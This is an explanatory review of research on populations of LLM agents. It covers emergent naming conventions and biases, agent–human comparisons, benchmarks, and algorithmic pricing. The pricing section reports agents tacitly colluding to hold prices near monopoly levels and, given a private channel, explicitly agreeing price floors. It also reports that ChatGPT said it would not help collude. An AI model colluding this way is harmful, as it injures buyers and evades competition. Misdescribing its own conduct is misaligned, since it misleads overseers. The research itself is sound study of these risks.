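Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M by giving a Llama 3.1 agent different short histories and recording its next choice. After one interaction, the agent nearly always kept a name that had matched and, after a mismatch, switched to the one its partner had chosen, whichever letter it was. The preference for M appeared at the third interaction. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped throughout its history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose to 56 per cent. Agents then met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it.

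The agents showed no overall bias until their third interaction. The researchers questioned agents one at a time and found that the later preference is a property of the individual model. It does not appear in tests that give the agent no history.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on a choice between two words. In this game, an agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in 1,365 different memory states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate populations without calling the model again. The simulations agreed closely with live runs. At least in this game, a researcher can work out what a population will do by testing a single agent with every history it might have and then simulating the encounters.

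The simulations covered eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Given "her" and "his", populations built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those built on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although the models' initial preferences were nearly identical.

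Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of converging runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and virtually all with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a handful of agents could easily miss a bias that decides every outcome in a large deployment.

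### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the original experiment's code removes every name except the matched one from an agent's list after a match. This makes later matches on that name more likely by construction, and they called it trivial that the model keeps choosing it.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection was data leakage, meaning that a model's training text contains the experiment or results from similar ones. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would "converge globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted the final outcome, even though the question implied that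 the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argued that agents with this knowledge may be reproducing published findings instead of developing a convention. In their view, disguising the names would not help, because models could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

The original researchers answered both points. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended pruning as a standard part of the naming game. What needs explaining, they wrote, is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one. On leakage they made three arguments:

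- When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The published literature on the naming game is mostly about populations.
- Agents that locked in their first successful name, as the models recommended, would hinder agreement across the population.
- Agents reciting a known outcome would not abandon an established convention, yet committed minorities overturned conventions and Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M unprompted.

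The objection that populations converge because agents prune their memories after a match does not hold up well. In the 2026 study by Flint and colleagues, agents drop their oldest interaction when memory is full and delete nothing after a match, yet almost all populations converged. The original paper also lists agents that still remember a mismatch after a later match, which pruning would have erased. Pruning also treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M won all 40 runs.

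Pruning does not guarantee agreement either. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) kept the theoretical game's pruning rule but let a model decide when it applied. The hearer saw its list and a proposed word, and answered yes or no. After a yes, both agents deleted every other word. Let π be the probability of a yes when the word is on the list and φ the probability when it is not. The researchers derived that a large population moves towards agreement only if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. If φ is zero, π must exceed one third.

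They report that all three of their models reached consensus, but Phi-3 at the lowest temperature had not done so after 175,000 interactions. This may be partly because their prompt included the question "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the proposed word. If w was already on the list, "no" was a sensible answer, but the program counted it as a failure to recognise a match.

On leakage, Barrie and Törnberg establish that models can identify this type of game and a good strategy for it, but not that this knowledge determines the agents' choices. The first argument in the reply is no stronger, because the prompt describes two players who will play 100 rounds together, and a model that answers "one opponent" is repeating that information.

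The argument about locking in is better. In the four-agent example, agents that locked in after step 2 would stay divided between Q and M for ever, so "repeat what worked" cannot produce a shared convention by itself. But a model might have learned a fuller rule from its training text, such as playing whatever most of its recent partners have played. A population of agents following that rule could converge, and enough committed agents could overturn its convention. So the reversals rule out a memorised outcome, but the agents could still be following a memorised strategy. The preference for M is the best evidence against copied results, since the theory of the naming game favours no letter over another, but it could still come from some other regularity in the training text.

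A researcher could test whether convergence depends on knowledge of the published findings by training two models that differ only in that one's training text excludes everything about coordination games and conventions. If populations of the filtered model converged as readily, the published findings would not be needed to explain convergence. If they failed to converge despite understanding the rules, the result would strongly support Barrie and Törnberg's argument. The test would be expensive, and only someone who controls the training data could run it.

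An easier approach is to remove the cues from the prompt. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents choose among meaningless five-letter strings, and the prompt leaves out any reward, goal of agreement or population. It still includes the fact that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, so a model could still recognise the naming game. Such recognition affects many other experiments with agents.

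### A thousand agents that see everyone's choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) first released their study as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. In August 2026, Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reported that the study had been published in *Science Advances*. Half of the agents start with one arbitrary opinion and half with the other. Instead of pairing agents, a program picks one at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and receive no reward, and the prompt does not tell them to agree.

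De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. In all the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 0, the agent chooses at random. With β = 1, it picks the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time, which matches that opinion's existing share, so the majority does not grow. With β = 3, it picks the first opinion 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows.

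Complete agreement requires a stronger force, β, in a larger group. Once nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the losing opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, however, β gets smaller as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β drops below the required value. In larger groups, complete agreement is extremely unlikely in any reasonable time.

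De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The evidence at that scale is thin, because in the preprint the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree comes from a single run and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result is based on its measured majority force.

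The preprint compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 250 relationships. The comparison is doubtful because a person has to remember those relationships, whereas each agent gets a complete and current list of opinions. Öz adds that the agents did not have to divide work or resist a mistaken majority.

The limit may reflect difficulty in reading long lists rather than a lack of social ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a re-analysis, reports that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but have more trouble detecting a narrow one as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues report that the models' performance on simple counting tasks changed little with length, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. Replacing the list with a tally, such as "520 for A, 479 for B", would test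 the explanation directly. If the critical size disappeared, the difficulty was in reading the list. That difficulty would also help explain why size has the opposite effect in the naming game, where an agent reads at most five past interactions however large the population is.

### Agents that see only their neighbours

In most real groups, people see the choices of only a few others. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment that Mason and Watts had run with people in 2012. Sixteen agents searched a 101 by 101 grid for 15 rounds. Each cell had a hidden payoff of up to 100 points, and every agent saw the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Across the eight networks tested, the average number of steps between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Mason and Watts had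 found that people earned more in networks with shorter paths, where discoveries spread faster.

He and colleagues ran 2,400 games, of which 960 used language-model agents built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The rest used search programs and a program that chose at random. Half of the language-model games used a default prompt, and the other half added a one-sentence instruction for each agent to choose its first cell at random.

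With the default prompt, 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid. The agents had agreed before any interaction, much as the naming-game agents had with the letter A. Here agreement was harmful because the sixteen agents together learned the value of only one cell. The added sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, whereas the difference between the best and worst networks was less than 3 points.

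Agents with random starts lost 1.4 points for each extra step of average path length, a statistically clear effect. With the default prompt, the estimated loss was 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8, which could be chance. He and colleagues conclude that random starts restored the network effect, but the default estimate is too imprecise to show clearly that the network mattered more in one condition than in the other.

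The agents also copied more than people did, and less selectively. Agents with random starts chose a cell close to a neighbour's previous choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for agents with the default prompt and 54 per cent for people. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation was only 0.42 for agents with random starts and 0.25 for those with the default prompt. By the last round the agents were two or three cells apart on average, while people were still about ten cells apart. Once all the agents are searching the same small area, the connections between them make little difference.

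The network's effect depends on the task. *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, a 2026 study, used the measured responses of eight models to simulate up to 10,000 agents. It found that the network's connectivity did not explain which belief the population reached. Populations built on four of the models confidently adopted false claims.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that the network connecting agents could prevent agreement. The agents had to agree on a colour despite being assigned different preferences. Those built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, closely followed the majority of their neighbours, yet on one network they reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. Runs with Mistral Large show how a group can get stuck. Most agents were surrounded by neighbours with their own colour and had no reason to change, while a few others occasionally switched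 back and forth.

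## Agents and people given the same experiment

He, Kuhlman and Deng could say that their agents copied more than people do because Mason and Watts had already run the same search with people. Human results used for comparison are called a human baseline. To use one, a researcher gives agents the same rules, payoffs and information that people had, then compares the results. Some differences remain even in a close replication. For example, the agents aren't paid, and they read a prompt instead of looking at a screen.

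### Averages, distributions and trajectories

Two groups can have the same average even if no member of one behaves like any member of the other. Suppose ten people and ten agents each play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Players 1–4 | Players 5–10 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Cooperate in 10 rounds | Cooperate in 0 rounds | 40% |
| Agents | Cooperate in 4 rounds | Cooperate in 4 rounds | 40% |

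A researcher might use the agents to predict what would happen if the six least cooperative players left. The agents' cooperation rate would stay at 40 per cent, but the people's would rise to 100 per cent, provided those who stayed played as before. The prediction would be 60 points too low even though the two groups started with the same average.

Comparing the distributions of individual rates would reveal this problem but could still miss others. A person who cooperates in the first four rounds and then stops has the same rate as an agent that cooperates in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10. To tell them apart, the researcher has to track how each player responds, round by round, to what their partners have just done.

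Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, made all three comparisons. Their baseline was a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Each player had four neighbours on a lattice of 625 players, or between 2 and 16 on an uneven network of 604. In a control version of each, the neighbours changed every round. The researchers replaced each player with an agent and called the options green and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

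They first tried nine open models on the lattice and kept the version of Llama 4 whose average came closest to people's. The spread below is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
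| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The researchers had picked the model for its average cooperation, which weakens this as evidence of similarity. Individual agents differed from one another much less than people did, except on the fixed uneven network.

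Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two distributions are. For groups of equal size, this means ranking each group's members from least to most cooperative, pairing members of the same rank, and averaging the gaps between them. The researchers compared the agents with hypothetical players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average. These random players were closer to people than the agents were on the fixed uneven network (0.074 against 0.091) and on the lattice with changing neighbours (0.125 against 0.136), but not on the uneven network with changing neighbours (0.126 against 0.109). The random players had the advantage of starting with the right average, but a language model should still beat them comfortably if it is to represent human variety.

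The agents may have behaved alike partly because of the scaffold. Each agent's prompt described only the previous round, so an agent could not hold a grudge or form a habit as a person can. The agents also varied more on the uneven networks, where their situations differed, than on the lattices. Giving agents brief personas, such as that of a student, made no consistent difference. Giving them a longer memory would better test whether the model itself lacks variety.

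The agents also followed different rules from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated. This effect was often stronger in the agents, but on the lattice, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but the agents' rules still didn't match people's.

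### Comparing the effect of a treatment

A difference in averages matters less if agents and people respond to a treatment in the same way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with changing partners. The payoffs matched those in Leibo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners, which makes sense because a player has less to gain by building trust with someone they may not meet again.

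None of the models reproduced this drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87 per cent. Gemma's drop, from 93 to 88 per cent, was the largest of any model. Phi's cooperation rose from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with changing ones. Across both versions, Phi's average of about 39 per cent was close to the 42 per cent for people, even though changing partners raised Phi's cooperation and lowered people's.

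The study is weak evidence about how large these differences are. The models are old, and Gao and Raffo did not repeat the games in independent runs. They only approximated changing partners, by having an agent that had been told its opponent would change play against an agent with no memory. The prompt also described the agent as a human with limited ability to compute strategies while telling it to choose "ONLY to maximize" its points, so a model could have followed either instruction.

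Comparisons of this kind are also difficult because people play with people and agents with agents, so the two groups soon face different behaviour. An agent that always cooperates with a cooperative copy of itself might defect quickly against a typical human partner. Researchers could control for this by showing agents the exact histories that people had seen and comparing only the next choice.

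*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of agents and people in strategic games and found that the differences are mostly in the same direction. Agents tend to be fairer than people, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. This pattern is less consistent than it sounds, because being more cooperative can mean being further from equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, but the equilibrium is to defect.

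The same result counts against Teo's explanation, at least for older models. He proposes that a human choice is the textbook solution plus a correction caused by people's limited ability to compute, and that a model retrieves the textbook solution without the correction, which would lead it to defect. Another study he cites fits his account better. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Agents with more reasoning ability played more as theory predicts and less as people do. Teo reports little about how large the differences are. He worked largely from abstracts, and his table lists two of the fifteen studies as having no human participants.

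### When one agent's mistake hides the effect

Experiments are harder to replicate when their results depend on what participants learn from each other. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, suppliers and queues. Independent teams had recently repeated all nine with people. Zhang and colleagues counted an experiment as replicated if the agents' data showed each of its effects in the same direction with a p-value below 0.01.

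In the five experiments with a single decision-maker, 37 of 55 replication attempts succeeded (67 per cent), compared with 17 of 44 (39 per cent) in the four with several interacting participants. The number of participants can't be the whole explanation, because results varied greatly among those four. Ten of the 11 models replicated an experiment about a manufacturer sharing forecasts with a supplier, but none fully replicated one about queues.

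In the queueing experiment, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product or keep $4. Each purchase can lengthen the wait for later customers. With a one-week wait, a good product is worth $6.50 and a bad one $3.00, and each further week of waiting reduces that value by $1. In one condition nobody knows whether the product is good, and in the other each customer has a 50 per cent chance of knowing. Customers who don't know can then learn from the wait, because a long one suggests that informed customers bought the product and a short one suggests that they turned it down.

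This works only if the informed customers choose sensibly, which only requires comparing two amounts of money. Agents built on Qwen 7B made the right choice 70 per cent of the time, and those built on the smallest Llama model only 39 per cent. Suppose good and bad products are equally common and informed customers make mistakes equally often with both. If they never made mistakes, one informed purchase would prove the product good. With 70 per cent accuracy, it would raise the probability that the product is good from 50 to 70 per cent, and with 39 per cent accuracy it would lower it to 39 per cent. The queue would therefore give the uninformed agents little information or mislead them, however well they reasoned.

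Stronger models failed differently, because each drew the right inference from only long waits or only short ones. When informed customers might be present, uninformed DeepSeek agents facing a three-week wait bought 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent otherwise, but they nearly always bought when the wait was short, without treating it as a warning sign. GPT-4 agents' purchases at a one-week wait fell from 100 to 11.7 per cent when informed customers might be present, but they treated longer waits only as a drawback. The overall statistical result is "not replicated" in all these cases, so Zhang and colleagues recommend checking each role separately. A researcher could go further by scripting the informed customers so that they never make mistakes.

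A model can replicate the direction of a human effect without matching its size. In a forecasting experiment that all 11 models replicated, people revised their forecasts by 89 per cent of their latest error in an unstable market, where the ideal was 94 per cent. GPT-4 revised its forecasts by only 33 per cent, so it also underreacted, but its shortfall was about twelve times as large.

### Two benchmarks

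Single comparisons are hard to generalise from, so researchers have begun to build standard sets of them. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HumanStudy-Bench, which turns 12 published studies, four of them about strategic interaction, into scripts for agents. It covers 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. The researchers tested ten models, mostly small or fast versions, with four kinds of prompt: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, and a full life story.

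The benchmark's Probability Alignment Score measures whether the human and agent data support the same conclusion. For a directional hypothesis, the benchmark converts each set of data into probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent. It then multiplies the matching probabilities and adds the results. If the human data make a positive effect 95 per cent likely and no effect 5 per cent likely, while the agent data give 10 and 90 per cent, the score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. Agent data that made all three outcomes equally likely would score 0.33.

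Average alignment scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, but many individual tests were near the extremes, with a quarter scoring above 0.9 and almost a third below 0.1. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. The best combination of model and prompt reached only 0.29 on a second score, which compares the size of effects and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Adding demographic details raised the alignment score by an average of 0.034, while adding life stories helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others.

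SILICA, a benchmark from August 2026, focuses on groups that interact over time. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 open models through five games with published human results. A test can fail to detect a difference from people because there is too little data, so he used equivalence tests. A model counted as matching people only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay inside a margin fixed beforehand.

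In the public goods game, people typically contribute about half of their money in the first round and much less by the tenth. Eight of 11 models matched the first-round figure, but none matched the last-round figure. The only model whose contributions fell had started at 15 per cent. The first-round matches may mean little, since half is an obvious default. One model contributed exactly half at the start and end of every run. A short program that contributes when others do came much closer to the human pattern than any of the language models, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent.

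Bin Tareaf also changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. In this version, a player scores more by rejecting any offer below 40, whereas people in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about 30. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold correctly. Among the others, Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were applying the usual human threshold. An agent can therefore look human because it repeats a human result, and changing the payoffs reveals this. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for leading models.

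### Agents as stand-ins for people

When agents and people behave differently in the same experiment, the result counts against using agents in place of people, but it is also a finding about the agents. In SILICA, giving players the option to pay to punish one another lowered final contributions in four of nine models, although it raises them among people. A sociologist could not use those four models as substitutes for people, while an engineer who planned to let such agents penalise each other would learn that this could backfire. A match with human behaviour should not reassure the engineer, because people also cheat, panic and hold grudges.

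Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend using agents as substitutes for people. One attraction is the low cost. At the mid-2025 prices that Larooij and Törnberg (2025) quote for a cheap model in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, 100 agents could have 100,000 exchanges for about $5. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying out ideas on agents before testing them on people. This is sensible if the agents only help decide what to test first. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, a researcher who dropped every idea that failed with agents would miss about half of the real effects.

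*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes replicating known results from simulating new situations, which often have no human data for comparison. Agents would be most valuable for the second use, but errors there are also the hardest to detect. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. They also found studies that checked the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects what people share, the researcher should compare sharing behaviour, because realistic writing style is poor evidence. Their literature search dates from March 2025 and one person classified the studies, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

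A researcher can test whether a simulation extends to new situations by using one condition to choose the model, then predicting the results of another before looking at the human data. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for its average on the fixed lattice, so their data from other conditions allow a rough version of this test. When neighbours changed every round, people's cooperation fell by about eight points on both the lattice and the uneven network. The agents' cooperation fell by five points on the lattice but rose by five on the uneven network, so the simulation would have predicted the wrong direction for the uneven network.

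## Pricing and trading experiments

Researchers who study agents as sellers can calculate what the sellers would earn if they competed fully and what they would earn if they acted as one company. They can compare the agents' profits with these two figures, so they do not need a human baseline. Most of these experiments test whether agents told only to make money will keep prices high together.

### The Bertrand game

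In the Bertrand game, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Suppose each unit costs a seller 10, buyers purchase 30 − *p* units when the lowest price is *p*, and sellers with the same price share the sales equally.

| Lowest price | Units sold | Joint profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 75 | 0.75 |
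| 20 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 75 | 0.75 |

The competitive price is 10. If the sellers charge more, any one of them can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so they undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. A company that owned all the sellers would charge 20, the joint-profit or monopoly price.

Repetition can make the high price stable. The discount factor δ is the value today of one point earned in the next round (or the probability that there will be a next round). Suppose *n* sellers charge 20 and all expect that any cut will send the price to 10 for ever. A seller that keeps to 20 earns 100/*n* per round, worth (100/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that charges a fraction less earns almost 100 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when

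δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. They can collude without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion, as long as each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them.

The collusion index in the last column measures how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

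Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Prices of 15 and 25 give the same index, because sellers lose profit by charging too much as well as too little. A researcher who reports only the index could mistake a market where sellers overcharge for one where they partly compete.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that later studies build on. The sellers' products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival keeps some customers. With two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

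The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run value of every price in every situation, 3,375 numbers in all. After each round it updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

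The learning rate α sets how much weight a new experience gets. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the ones with the highest estimates. They had no information about demand and no instruction to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Across the settings, the average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90.

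Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program may charge too much because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. They cite a study by Waltman and Kaymak in which short-sighted programs with no memory restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones. Programs that cannot remember a price cut cannot punish it, so the result looks like poor learning rather than collusion.

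They therefore tested their own programs under conditions where collusion should fail. Without a memory of past prices, the programs made only modest gains over the competitive level. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, and 0.12 of what remained could arise because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive one. With memory and the higher discount factor restored, the programs responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. Together, the controls and this punishment of price cuts are much better evidence of collusion than the index.

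The main practical weakness is that the programs were slow to settle. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds, and few firms would let software experiment with their prices for that long.

### Language models and the wording of the prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market for runs of 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The prompt left out the demand curve and the fact that the competitor was a program.

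The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while P2 encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but P1 led to clearly higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, P1 agents consistently agreed that undercutting the competitor usually sells more, so they had this information even though their prompt left it out. The wording seems to have changed what the agents attended to.

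In a further test, the researchers told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 with P2, although this instruction should weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when agents were given a specific discount factor, prices were high at high factors and fell steadily to competitive levels as the factor was lowered. The findings are compatible, because "sooner is better" is true of every discount factor below 1, including those high enough to sustain collusion.

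Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, giving a collusion index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 was less collusive than GPT-4 had been with this prompt, but its profit was still well above the competitive level. The memory system was also different, so the newer model may not explain the whole drop.

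A user could not have learned any of this by asking ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues estimated from ordinary play how an agent's price depended on its own and its rival's previous prices. When the rival's previous price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower with P1 and about 0.2 cents lower with P2. P1 agents also stuck more closely to their own last price, so their reactions faded more slowly. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

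The punishment looks too small to deter price cuts. In this market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.82 for one round raises its profit for that round by about 13 per cent. If the rival responded at the average P1 rate, its lower prices over the following rounds would cost the seller only about a quarter of that gain. Agents may react more sharply to a large or repeated cut, but an average over mostly ordinary rounds would hide this.

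An agent can still keep its price high because it *expects* retaliation. To test this, Fish and colleagues used a technique they call implantation. They restarted saved runs just before a chosen round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it set a price. Over 3,024 restarts, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Erasing the notes might have raised prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when the researchers did the same with sentences about undercutting, so the content of the plan affected the price.

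Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so the implanted sentences were not typical of what the agents wrote. Worry about price wars is one cause of the high prices, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the main one.

### Sellers with a private channel

Fish and colleagues' agents could influence each other only through prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes pricing runs in which agents could also talk. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent had already pointed out that everyone's wholesale cost was 10, warned that "a price war just burns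 everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone do not prove it, because competition can also produce them. In the example at the start of this section, the sellers' prices are identical both when they all charge 20 and when competition has driven them all down to 10.

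Anthropic does not report the price levels, the demand curve, the number of runs or which models it used, so nobody can calculate a collusion index from its account. It also does not say whether the agents kept to the agreed price floors. The messages are good evidence that these agents will propose and accept a price agreement when they can do so privately, but the runs without a channel are much weaker evidence.

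### Collusion or identical reasoning

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they may set the same price without taking account of one another. Three treatments can help distinguish this from collusion.

| Treatment | If expected retaliation holds the price up | If copies choose the same price independently |
|---|---|---|
| Mix different models in one market | Prices can still meet and stay high | Prices differ |
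| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut too, then return | Rivals do not react |
| Hide rivals' prices | Prices fall | Prices stay the same |

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran the mixed-model treatment with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies, set to minimum reasoning. The agents could not communicate. Each of 11 combinations of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows the single-model markets, the two-model markets without GPT, and the fully mixed market. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

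| Sellers | Mean collusion index | Mean price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

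Identical reasoning explains some of the high prices. All Gemini agents opened at 3.00 in every run, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed there, far above the monopoly price. Each agent in those 4 runs earned less than half the competitive profit, and one that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 13 times as much in that round. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, which is a reason not to treat such notes as proof of collusion. The GPT agents did not compete either, despite their negative index. In most of their runs, prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

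It cannot explain the mixed markets. Claude agents always opened at 2.50 and Gemini agents at 3.00, yet when two of each shared a market, they usually ended up at exactly the same price, close to the monopoly level, which they can only have done by responding to each other. Across all combinations, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee's conclusion that the particular models matter more than their variety is reasonable, but the evidence on individual combinations is weak, because none of the seven mixed markets differs clearly from its single-model counterparts in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

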